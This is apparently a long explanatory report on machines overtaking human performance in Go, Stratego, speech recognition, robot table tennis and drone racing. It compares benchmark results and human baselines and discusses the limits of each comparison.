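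The transformer's defeats suggest that the convolutional network was not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation. They found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the vulnerability. In the nine-round experiment, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defence.

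### What "superhuman" means in Go

KataGo and the later versions of AlphaGo are superhuman in the sense that they beat the best people when both sides play normally. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a program must also avoid losing through blunders that a person would not make, and KataGo fails it. The matches of 2016 and 2017 are therefore good evidence for when programs overtook people in normal play, but they don't show that programs judge every position better than people do.

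The size of AI's lead in normal play is also uncertain. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo in which he received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He resigned the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Some analysts had suggested he might need as many as six stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

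The match conditions limited KataGo's search. It had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Three games are also too few to measure the gap. Before the match, Shin said that people cannot beat AI in an even game but that three stones would favour the human side, according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. A lead of two or three stones under these conditions fits both that judgment and the result. Human players may also have become stronger. The professional Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that even three stones would have been difficult if people had not spent ten years training with Go programs.

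### Stratego and other hidden-information games

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players learn the rank of an opposing piece only when it fights one of theirs. Hidden information makes search harder because a program has only partial information about the position it is searching from. It also makes predictable play dangerous. A player who always hides the flag in the same corner will soon lose it, so good players vary their choices at random.

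Poker programs dealt with hidden information on a smaller scale. Libratus beat four professionals in 2017 and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. Both played Texas hold'em, in which a player can hold 1,326 different hands. Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the pieces, far too many for the methods that worked in poker.

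*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind system that used self-play without search. Its learning rule was designed to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, a strategy that opponents cannot exploit. DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert players on the website Gravon and ranked third there, but the best human players remained stronger.

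*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which overtook them. Over three weeks, it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history, winning 15, losing one and drawing four. Counting draws as half a win, it scored 85%, close to DeepNash's score but against a much stronger opponent. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

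Ataraxos has one network for arranging its pieces and another for moving them. A third network estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements from this third network, plays each candidate move forward from them and shifts its move probabilities towards the moves that did best. The search took 1.26 seconds per move on average. During self-play, the training procedure at first kept the program's choices close to random and made large adjustments, then gradually reduced the randomness and the size of the adjustments. This prevented the program from cycling through the same strategies, as a rock-paper-scissors player might by always switching to whatever beats the last choice.

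Training took a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, plus four days on four chips for the third network, and cost a few thousand dollars. The main training run used about a 500th as much compute as DeepNash's and a thirtieth as many games. Jones's scaling law applies to a single method, and here a better method produced a stronger player with far less compute.

Niemeijer could adapt between games while Ataraxos could not, so the match also tested, to a limited extent, whether Ataraxos had exploitable weaknesses. Twenty games are far fewer than the attackers had against KataGo, so they don't rule out a similar flaw.

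Programs have since beaten top players at other games with hidden information, at similarly low cost. Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to beat three two-time world champions at Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for Generals.io, an online strategy game, that was trained in seven days on four graphics chips. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

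## Speech recognition, on the telephone and in noisy rooms

Machines matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls between strangers in 2016 or 2017, depending on how carefully the transcribers worked. Leading systems in 2026 still had error rates of 30% or more on recordings of meetings. Speech recognition therefore has no single date when machines overtook people, unlike chess and Go.

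### Telephone calls between strangers

Speech researchers started with easy test sets that had small vocabularies and fixed grammar, then progressed to newspaper articles read aloud and later to news broadcasts. In the 1990s they moved on to Switchboard, in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic by telephone. People in conversation hesitate, correct themselves and slur words, so they are much harder to transcribe than someone reading aloud. CallHome, a companion set, contains calls between friends and relatives, who talk even more casually. The best-known test, created by the US standards agency NIST in 2000, has about 21,000 words from each of these two sets.

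The error rate on Switchboard was stuck at around 15% in the mid-2000s (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*). Deep neural networks, which use much more of the surrounding sound and text to identify each word, ended that plateau. IBM reached 8.0% in May 2015 (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015, *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*). Microsoft reached 6.2% in September 2016 (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016, *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System*) and 5.8% a month later. As in Go before 2006, progress had stalled well below human level until researchers found a better method.

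### Two human baselines

Microsoft presented the 5.8% result as matching human accuracy. Researchers had long quoted a human error rate of 4%, but Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced that figure to a "personal communication" and measured the rate again. They added the NIST recordings to a batch of audio that a company was transcribing for Microsoft, without telling the transcribers about the experiment. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the transcript. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, against 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system. The difference on Switchboard is about 20 words in 21,000, which is not statistically significant.

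IBM's researchers thought 5.9% was high and ran a stricter test, described in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). Three transcribers with good records worked independently, taking 12 to 14 hours for each hour of audio, and a fourth checked their work. The best of the three had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system had 5.5% and 10.3%, so the team concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

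| Date | Who or what transcribed | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| October 2016 | Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| March 2017 | IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| March 2017 | IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft's system | 5.1% | – |
| May 2021 | IBM's system | 4.3% | 6.8% |

The human error rate on CallHome fell mostly because IBM's transcribers omitted fewer words than Microsoft's. Microsoft's transcribers omitted "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted them 20 and 18 times. Context probably helped IBM's transcribers, who could listen to the entire conversation, whereas Microsoft's heard short clips of one side of a call, as its system did.

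Microsoft's human baseline estimates the accuracy a customer gets from a professional service, while IBM's is closer to the best a person can do with plenty of time. Both teams also made choices that lowered the human error rate. IBM picked the best transcriber after seeing the scores, although the other two were close behind on Switchboard, at 5.2% and 5.6%. Stolcke and Droppo (2017) acknowledge in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that Microsoft's team adjusted the formatting of the human transcripts by trial and error to remove mismatches with the reference. An earlier study by the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the recordings, found that very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1 to 4.5% of words in similar calls, while quick ones disagreed on 9.6%. The human error rate therefore depends on effort, and it isn't obvious which level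 of effort to compare with a machine.

Microsoft's next system matched IBM's best transcriber on Switchboard in August 2017. IBM's own system matched that transcriber on CallHome in 2021, four years after parity there had seemed far off. However, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) note in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* that they had tuned some of the system's settings on the NIST test itself. On two similar tests from 2002 and 2004, the system had error rates of 6.3% and 5.2%, slightly worse than the 6.0% and 4.7% that IBM had measured for people.

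### What people and machines get wrong

Stolcke and Droppo compared the errors made by the system and by human transcribers in Microsoft's 2016 experiment and found them surprisingly alike. Speakers who were hard for the system to transcribe also tended to be hard for people, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. Both made most of their errors on short words such as "a", "and" and "it". At a conference, the researchers showed visitors, most of whom had some experience in speech processing, the human and machine transcripts beside the correct one. The visitors picked out the human transcript in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is close to chance.

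The most noticeable difference was that the system wrote "uh-huh" or a similar word in place of "uh" or "um" 29 times on Switchboard, while people did so four times. This mistake reverses the meaning, because speakers say "uh" to keep their turn and "uh-huh" to invite the other person to go on. Even so, it added only about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. People left out more words than the system but misheard fewer.

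Of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test, 36 also appear in the training data, and IBM's researchers had suspected that this familiarity helped the system. Microsoft's system had a lower error rate on those 36 speakers (5.9%) than on the other four (7.5%), but human transcribers, who had no such training, showed almost the same gap (6.0% and 7.7%). The four new speakers were apparently just harder to understand, though the group is too small to rule out a modest benefit from familiarity.

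### From separate models to one network

For decades, speech recognisers consisted of separate parts, which engineers combined with a rule of probability:

P(words | audio) ∝ P(audio | words) · P(words)

An acoustic model estimates the first factor on the right, which is how well the sounds fit the words. A language model estimates the second, which is how likely anyone is to use those words in that order. Suppose a recording fits "the sale ends on Friday" and "the sail ends on Friday" equally well. If the language model gives the first sentence 500 times the probability of the second, the system's overall score for the first is also 500 times as high.

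The acoustic models in Microsoft's 2016 system, trained on about 2,000 hours of calls, estimated every 10 milliseconds which of about 9,000 sound units was present in the audio. A dictionary linked the sounds to about 30,000 words. A simple language model, based on counts of short word sequences, helped produce 500 candidate transcripts, and neural language models then reranked them. For one of the acoustic models, reranking cut the error rate on Switchboard from 8.6% to 6.6%. Combining several acoustic models reduced it to 5.8%.

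An end-to-end system uses a single network to turn audio directly into text. Its encoder converts the sound into lists of numbers, and its decoder writes the text piece by piece, each time giving most weight to the relevant part of the recording. In Tüske and colleagues' experiments, one such network without a separate language model had error rates of 4.7% on Switchboard and 7.6% on CallHome, better than Microsoft's collection of models in 2017. The 4.3% record came from combining four end-to-end networks with extra language models.

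The newer methods also needed less transcribed audio. With 300 hours, IBM's best combination reached an error rate of 5.0% on Switchboard, about the same as Microsoft's 2017 system achieved with 2,000 hours. On CallHome, however, the smaller training set gave an error rate of 10.0%, compared with 6.8% for the larger one.

### Whisper and its successors

OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, applied the end-to-end approach to far more data. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio in many languages, according to *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (2025). That is about 340 times as much as Microsoft and IBM used for Switchboard. Researchers call this kind of training weak supervision because transcripts collected at this scale vary in quality. Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments, and markers in its input specify the language and whether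 to transcribe or translate.

Other developers start with audio that has no transcripts. In this method, called self-supervised learning, a network first learns to predict hidden parts of recordings, and then needs far fewer transcribed examples to learn a language. Meta's Omnilingual model uses it to cover more than 1,600 languages.

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems on 12 datasets. As of 27 March 2026, Cohere's Transcribe had the lowest average error rate on short English clips, at 5.42%. That is 27% lower than the 7.44% of Whisper Large v3, from 2023, but only 0.34 percentage points separated the top five systems. On longer English recordings, the best system, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, had an error rate of 7.3%, compared with 11.2% for Whisper.

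Most of the leading open models combine an encoder trained on speech with a decoder that was originally a text-only language model. This partly restores the old division of labour, since the decoder learns which words tend to follow one another from huge amounts of text before it learns anything about sound. Covering many languages tends to make a model somewhat less accurate in English. The error rate of one Nvidia model rose from 6.05% to 6.32% when the company extended it from English alone to 25 languages, and Meta's 1,600-language model has an error rate of 8.14%.

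### How errors fall as models grow

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reported that speech recognition errors fall as a power law as the training set grows, and that a better network design lowers the curve without making it steeper.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of measurement for model size in *OWLS*. They trained seven Whisper-style models, from 0.25 billion to 18 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on the same 180,000 hours of audio in 150 languages. For each language they fitted a power law, error = a · N^(−b), with the number of parameters N in place of compute. These curves explained about 95% of the variation in error with model size. The table shows the seven English results on FLEURS, a test of sentences read aloud, beside a power law fitted to them, with a = 11.2, b = 0.155 and N in billions.

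| Parameters (billions) | Measured error | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 13.9% |
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 9.7% | 11.2% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| 9 | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| 18 | 7.7% | 7.2% |

The measured errors fall faster than the power law at first and more slowly at the end. A curve that levels off just under 8% would fit them better. The average error rate on six other English tests also fell more slowly as models grew, by about 16% with each doubling in size up to 2 billion parameters but by only about 5% per doubling from 2 billion to 9 billion.

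A pure power law has no floor, so it cannot represent such a limit. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) includes a floor in its formula, an "irreducible loss" that remains however large the model and its training set become. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, though, the floor may be due to the training data, which was the same for every model size.

More data of the same kind didn't help much. When the team gave a model with 1 billion parameters between 11,000 and 180,000 hours of audio, its error rates in many languages soon levelled off. Adding 180,000 hours from YouTube, with different speakers and subjects, greatly improved its results in Korean, Polish and Dutch. The YouTube audio made little difference to the largest model, whose error rate stayed at 2.0% on LibriSpeech, a set of English audiobooks, and fell only from 15.2% to 15.0% on a set of Korean conversations.

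### Noise, whispers and several people talking

The leaderboard's short clips are much easier than a recording of a whole meeting. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) tested seven systems on meetings, and four of them also appear on the leaderboard:

| System | Leaderboard, short clips | Meetings, clean audio | Meetings, noisy audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 5.8% | 33.1% | 43.4% |
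| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.8% | 30.4% | 35.8% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 6.2% | 31.9% | 39.7% |
| Nvidia Parakeet v3 | 6.3% | 32.7% | 42.3% |

Omitted words made up over 70% of errors on the clean meetings for every system except ElevenLabs's. Overlapping speech is a likely cause. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) notes that systems tend to transcribe only one speaker when people talk over each other. The meeting test has no human baseline, so part of the gap between the columns may come from speech that people couldn't make out either.

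Whisper errs in the opposite direction, by inventing text. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of nine dictation setups, found that one version of Whisper was the most accurate on quiet and whispered English, with error rates of 5.5% and 7.7%, but it produced text for every clip that contained no speech. Another setup had an error rate of 61% on whispers even with its silence filter turned off, almost entirely because it dropped words. A third, which received the audio already cut at the speaker's pauses, missed only 1.8% of whispered words.

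A few studies have given people and machines the same recordings:

- *Radio.* *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) found that a machine's transcripts differed from a person's in 5.1% of words, while two people's transcripts differed in 2.6%. If people and machines make their mistakes independently, each person was wrong about 1.3% of the time and the machine about 3.9%, or three times as often. The ratio is approximate, because the researchers used 600 clips for the first comparison and only 100 of them for the second.
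- *Emergency radio.* *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) had people and machines transcribe New Jersey licence plates from degraded audio. Online workers generally did better than Google's system and two sizes of Whisper. A licence plate offers few clues from context, so a language model is of little help.
- *Background noise.* *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* reviews earlier listening tests. In one, Whisper Large v3 beat native English speakers in most kinds of noise but only equalled them in recordings of a noisy pub. In another, with English spoken as a second language, an earlier large version of Whisper was the only one of four systems to match people, and only when the noise was fairly low. Echoes alone raised Whisper's error rate by 2 to 16 percentage points, with the amount depending on the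 size of the model.

The best systems can therefore beat people in some kinds of steady noise, but people still did better on clear radio speech and on the licence plates.

### Languages, accents and children

The largest measured gaps are between languages. Chen and colleagues' model with 9 billion parameters had an error rate of 8.5% in English, which had 73,000 hours of training audio. It averaged 45% across the 50 languages with the least training audio, all under 35 hours. A model with 1 billion parameters averaged 59% on those languages, so larger models narrow the gap, but most of it remains.

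Error rates depend on a language's writing system as well as on the amount of training data. Spanish is written much as it sounds, and after 2,000 hours of training audio the 18-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 9.0% in Spanish, not far from its 7.7% in English. In Chinese and Japanese, the same sounds can be written in several ways. Even the small models identified the sounds well in these languages, and the larger models were better mainly at choosing the right characters.

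A few hundred hours of transcribed speech can make speech recognition usable in a language. *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025) adapted an existing model to Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. The error rate was 9.8% with 200 hours of transcribed speech and 7.1% with 1,400. At that rate, each doubling of the data removes about a tenth of the errors.

Error rates can differ just as widely between dialects of one language. Whisper Large v3 got 26.9% of characters wrong on Taiwanese Mandarin, against 5.1% on a standard test of mainland Mandarin. The two tests use different recordings, so dialect may not explain the whole gap. Chen and colleagues' largest model reduced the Taiwanese figure to 18.7%, while their smallest got 50.2% wrong. *Beyond Word Error Rate* found errors on Saudi and Emirati Arabic that all the dictation systems shared, so users can't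 avoid them by switching between those systems.

Accents within English receive less attention in the main rankings. The leaderboard's long recordings include CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African American speakers, but Srivastav and colleagues publish an average over several datasets instead of a score for each group of speakers. None of the 12 datasets is a collection of children's speech. A high rank therefore does not guarantee accuracy for a child or for someone with an uncommon accent.

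Everyday products can also do much worse than the leading systems. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) tested seven captioning services on clear recordings of standard and non-standard American English. Google Meet had the highest error rate, averaging 31% across the two. Viewers who saw captions with errors gave lower ratings to both the speakers and what they said.

### Why scores on Switchboard flattened

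The best published error rate on Switchboard fell by 36% in the 27 months to August 2017, but by only 16% in the next 45 months. Such a slowdown could come from mistakes in the reference transcript, real disagreement about what the speakers said, or a limit to the systems themselves.

Mistakes in the reference transcript mattered a great deal. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to check it against the audio. The linguist could consult transcripts from four human services but none from machines, so the corrections are unlikely to favour machines. Most of the corrections restored contractions, because a script had expanded every one, turning "I'm" into "I am".

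The corrected transcript lowered the measured error rate of IBM's 2021 system from 4.4% to 2.7%. Fairer scoring of hesitations, words like "uh-huh" and alternative spellings lowered it further, to 2.3%. Nearly half the errors originally counted therefore came from the transcript and the scoring rather than the system.

Under the new scoring, the two best human services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, about twice that of IBM's system. Part of this gap arises because people often leave out stutters and repeated words that don't affect the meaning. Of the words each wrote down, the people got about 2.6% wrong and IBM's system 1.9%. IBM's system also had the advantage of receiving audio already cut into separate utterances. Microsoft's commercial service, which had to work from whole calls, had an error rate of 4.5%, level with the human services. It cost about 3 cents a minute, while the human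 services charged $1.25 and $2.75.

Further gains on Switchboard may not mean better speech recognition, because careful transcribers themselves disagree on about 4% of the words. They disagree partly because people on the telephone run words together and refer to things that only they know about. A system with a 2.3% error rate can improve its score by learning the conventions of one transcript, without understanding speech any better. Progress on Switchboard has therefore flattened mostly because the test is saturated. IBM's results support this. Between 2017 and 2021, its error rate fell by 34% on CallHome, where systems had more room to improve, compared with 22% on Switchboard.

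The errors on meetings are too frequent to have the same explanation. Even quick transcribers disagree on fewer than 10% of the words in a telephone call, while the best systems get at least 30% of the words in a meeting wrong. People would also find the meetings harder to transcribe than telephone calls, but probably not enough to explain that gap, so much of it is likely due to a real weakness in the systems.

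## Table tennis and drone racing

A board game's rules fit into a few pages of code, so a program can practise on an exact copy of the game. No simulation exactly reproduces the real balls, motors and air that a robot has to deal with in a sport, and the robot has only a fraction of a second to act. Machines have nonetheless begun to beat leading players at drone racing and table tennis. Autonomous drones have won races against human champions since 2022, though a human won the final in Abu Dhabi in January 2026. Between February and April 2026, Sony AI's table tennis robot Ace won at least one match against seven of the eight professionals it faced.

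Robot table tennis contests began in 1983, but for four decades most robots only kept up friendly rallies with people. In 2024 David D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google presented a robot arm that beat human beginners, according to *Robot Server*. Their system treated a match as a series of short exchanges, each starting when the opponent hit the ball and ending when the robot returned it or the ball went out of play. Many earlier tests also used modified equipment that limited the ball's speed and spin, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). Ace uses standard equipment and plays much stronger opponents.

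### Cameras, delays and the arm

Ace has to measure the ball's spin as well as its position and speed, because spin bends the ball's path and changes how it bounces. Nine cameras around the court each take 200 pictures a second, and software combines their views to locate the ball to within millimetres. Three other devices can measure the spin up to 700 times a second by tracking the logo on the ball as it turns. Each has a telephoto lens, moving mirrors that keep it aimed at the ball, and an event-based sensor, which registers changes in brightness instead of taking whole pictures.

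Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, locates the ball in 10.2 milliseconds, according to the company's *Ace Research Project*. Its total delay between seeing and acting is 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026). A ball hit at 20 metres per second travels the length of the table in roughly 160 milliseconds, so a person standing close to the table has to start moving before they can react to the shot, guessing its direction from the opponent's swing. Ace can watch the ball for most of its flight before responding.

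The arm has eight joints, two that slide and six that rotate. Ace's project leader, Peter Dürr, told Dunham of Reuters that competitive shots need at least eight: three for the racket's position, two for its angle and three for the speed and strength of the shot. A cup on the arm holds the ball so that Ace can serve with one arm.

### Practice in simulation

Ace learned its strokes by reinforcement learning, which takes far more attempts than a real arm could make, so the training took place in a simulation. The simulation has to predict where a spinning ball will go. The standard equation for its acceleration in flight is:

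acceleration = g − k₁ · |v| · v + k₂ · (ω × v)

Here g is gravity, v is the ball's velocity and ω is its spin. The second term is air resistance, and the third is the sideways, upward or downward push from the spin. A table tennis ball weighs 2.7 grams, so at 20 metres per second the air resistance is about five times its weight. At that speed, a 5% error in k₁ would put the ball's predicted position off by about 2 centimetres after one length of the table.

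Sony AI's engineers built separate models of the ball's flight, its bounce on the table and its contact with the racket. Each combines equations of this kind with a machine-learning model that corrects their errors. Some errors appeared only when Ace played harder hitters. The flight model overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, so real smashes dropped later than it predicted. Some of Ace's own smashes that landed on the table in simulation flew past the end of it in reality.

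The training used two neural networks. The policy network controls the arm, and the critic network estimates how much reward the policy's actions will lead to. Training shifts the policy towards actions the critic rates highly. In simulation, the critic received the exact state of the ball, while the policy received only the kind of imperfect measurements it would get in a match. This made the critic's estimates more accurate than camera data alone would have allowed. Ace could play without the exact state because the critic was needed only during training. Dürr initially doubted that this method, called a privileged critic, would work on a physical robot. With it, the policy learned to combine its sensor readings and anticipate the ball's path.

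The simulated rallies started from shots recorded in human play. The policy then ran on the real arm without further training, updating its commands 1,000 times a second. A separate part of the system chooses the type of shot, which adds variety and makes Ace harder to predict.

### Matches against elite players and professionals

In April 2025 Ace played the seven matches that Sony AI reported in *Nature* a year later. Five were against elite players, whom Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With—and Beat—Elite Table Tennis Players* describes as having at least ten years' experience and training about 20 hours a week. According to Notebookcheck, Ace won three of those five matches and seven of their 13 games. It lost to both professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, winning one game across the two matches.

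The results against elite players are consistent with equal strength, since a player exactly as good as the opponents would win at least three of five matches half the time. Ace did serve better, winning 16 points directly from serves while the five elite players together won eight, according to Sony AI (2026). It also returned over 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns per second. Players can produce more than 160 turns per second, so the 75% figure leaves out the heaviest spins.

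In December 2025 Ace beat two elite players and one of two professionals. From February to April 2026 it played eight professionals, all facing it for the first time. The table gives the results of these matches from Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Men and women have separate world rankings.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | Games Ace won | External umpires |
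|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 3 of 3 | 6 of 7 | Yes |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 5 of 6 | 11 of 14 | No |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | No |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 1 of 3 | 3 of 7 | Yes |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | No |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 1 of 2 | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 6 | No |

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches: 13 of 14 against women, but only 4 of 10 against men. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, thought it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, because men with more power or better serves could break through its defence. Her estimate for the men's ranking looks generous, since Ace lost most of its matches against men who had never ranked higher than 99th, including all three against the lowest-ranked.

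Each match was the best of three games. International singles matches are usually the best of five or seven, which gives the stronger player a better chance of winning. Four games ended 11–10, although international rules require a two-point lead. Nature Asia describes the April 2025 matches as following the rules of Japan's professional league. Fourteen of the 24 matches were internal tests without external umpires. Ace won ten of those and seven of the ten with umpires, so there is no sign that the lack of umpires helped it.

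It is harder to judge how much Ace gained from being unfamiliar to its opponents. Hirano said that she could exploit a human opponent's emotions and expectations, but had no idea what the robot was thinking. If Sony AI's table lists the matches in order of play, Ace won its first match against six of the eight players and won 11 of the 16 later matches, only a slight drop. Ryuzaki, however, lost the first match 3–11, 2–11 and then won the next two. Only Shiomi came back on another day, and lost both matches.

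Several matches in one afternoon give a player little time to find a weakness. Jacobs reports in *Sony AI builds a table tennis robot that reacts faster than humans* that Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both beaten and lost to Ace, found that it tends to answer complicated spin with similar spin but returns simple serves in a way that is easier to attack. Dürr acknowledged that professionals are very good at adapting to an opponent, and said his team was working on this. The Go program KataGo looked unbeatable until people searched systematically for its weaknesses. Professionals have not yet had months to do the same with Ace.

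### What changed in a year

Between the April 2025 matches and those of 2026, Sony AI changed nearly every part of the system:

- *Networks.* The policy roughly doubled in size, to 4.5 million weights, and the critic grew about eightfold, to 51.5 million. This substantially increased the reward that the policy earned in training. One policy now performs nine types of shot (three directions combined with three kinds of spin), for which Ace previously needed a collection of networks.
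- *Match data.* The engineers added shots from the April 2025 matches and from internal tests against professionals to the training. They also used the new data to improve all three physics models.
- *Positioning.* A new reward encouraged Ace to anticipate the ball and get into position early, leaving enough time after the bounce for a good stroke. Hirano noticed the effect: the robot moved ahead quickly, stopped and then hit, so its shots were hard to read.
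- *Serves.* A more efficient search found new serves in simulation. The engineers varied the simulated toss, so fewer of those serves failed on the real robot.
- *Arm.* Redesigned parts made it more than 4 kilograms lighter, and two joints received stronger motors.
- *Ball detection.* The delay fell from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds.

Because the changes happened at the same time, the match results can't show how much each contributed. Ace now hits the ball about as fast as the professionals but still can't match their heaviest spin. The professionals' shots were no faster than those of Ace's opponents in April 2025, but they had much more spin. Sony AI therefore expects that adding spin could make Ace stronger.

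Ace also tends to hit the ball soon after the bounce, even when stepping back would give it a better shot. Dürr's team did not intend this habit and thinks it may limit the variety of Ace's play. Sony AI's chief scientist, Peter Stone, said in April 2026 that some people were still better than Ace and that its hardware and strategy could both improve.

### Drones against champions

In drone racing, pilots steer drones by remote control through a series of gates, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. An autonomous drone has to find the gates and control its motors itself. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that top speeds at an annual academic competition rose from 0.6 metres per second in 2016 to 2.5 in 2019. A drone from Delft University of Technology reached 9.2 metres per second in 2019, in a contest with more prize money, and the University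 of Zurich's Swift reached about 22 in 2022. The paper's own drone, also called MonoRace, reached 28.2 in 2025. Tracks and drones differed, so these speeds are only a rough measure of skill.

Swift, described in *Nature* in 2023, was the first autonomous drone to beat human champions in head-to-head races, winning 15 of 25 against three of them. Its policy learned in simulation and controlled total thrust and rate of rotation, as a pilot does with the control sticks. The drone estimated its movement using a stereo camera and a motion sensor, and a neural network corrected the estimate by finding the gates.

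The conditions suited Swift in some respects. The team had trained it for one indoor track, about 25 metres square, and its performance suffered when the lighting changed, according to Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*. Swift raced without outside help, but an external tracking system had supplied measurements for tuning it. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) gives Swift a faster best lap than the best human, 5.11 seconds against 5.19, but a lower top speed, 19.4 metres per second against 21.5. (These speeds were calculated differently from those above.) Swift must therefore have gained its time by flying a shorter line or losing less speed in the turns.

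*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) reports that another Zurich drone outraced the same three champions in time trials in June 2022. This drone had more help, because cameras around the arena gave it a nearly perfect measurement of its position. It also reacted with less delay than the pilots, who had a week to practise on the track.

Bosello and colleagues, at Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), removed some of these advantages. They raced on a track that had never had external tracking, and put lead-filled copies of the autonomous drone's computer and stereo camera on the human's drone so both drones weighed the same. The human won, with a best lap of 5.04 seconds to the autonomous drone's 5.60. But the autonomous drone followed a cautious route, planned for a thrust of 3.8 times its weight, although its motors could produce about seven times.

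### One camera in Abu Dhabi

In April 2025 the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League limited autonomous drones to a single forward-facing camera and a motion sensor. Drones and human pilots competed in a knockout tournament, flying two laps through 11 gates in a hall 100 metres long. The autonomous system MonoRace beat three former world champions, one in each round, and recorded the fastest time, 16.56 seconds.

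The pilots didn't finish any of those three heats, and in the final MonoRace didn't finish either. The tournament is therefore better evidence of the drone's speed than of its reliability. The fastest human time in the knockout was 19.14 seconds, more than two seconds slower than the drone's. Two other autonomous drones lost their quarter-finals to human pilots because the drones didn't complete the course.

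MonoRace's policy also learned entirely in simulation, but its developers handled errors in the simulation differently from Sony AI. They varied the simulated drone's thrust, drag and motor response, often by 40 or 50% in either direction, instead of trying to match one real drone as closely as possible. A policy that can fly all these versions is likely to cope with the real drone, even if no version matches it exactly. With this method, called domain randomisation, real completion times were close to simulated ones. The simulator predicted crashes less well, because it left out many of the errors that the vision system makes in real flight.

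The policy has only three layers of 64 neurons and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. A second neural network finds the gates in the camera images, and other software compares the gates' corners with a map of the track to calculate the drone's position. When the forces in sharp turns exceeded the motion sensor's range, as they sometimes did, the software used a model of the drone's physics instead. This prevented the kind of crash that had happened twice in earlier flights. On one flight, the drone completed the course even though interference had spoiled half its images.

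A human won the next championship, in January 2026, when Minchan Kim, the world champion, beat TII's drone 5–4 in a best-of-nine final. TII's drone had the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.03 seconds, but clipped a gate in the deciding heat, according to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* (2026). Kim often let the drone lead and relied on clean laps while the drone made mistakes.

| Races | Autonomous drone | Its sensors in the race | Result |
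|---|---|---|---|
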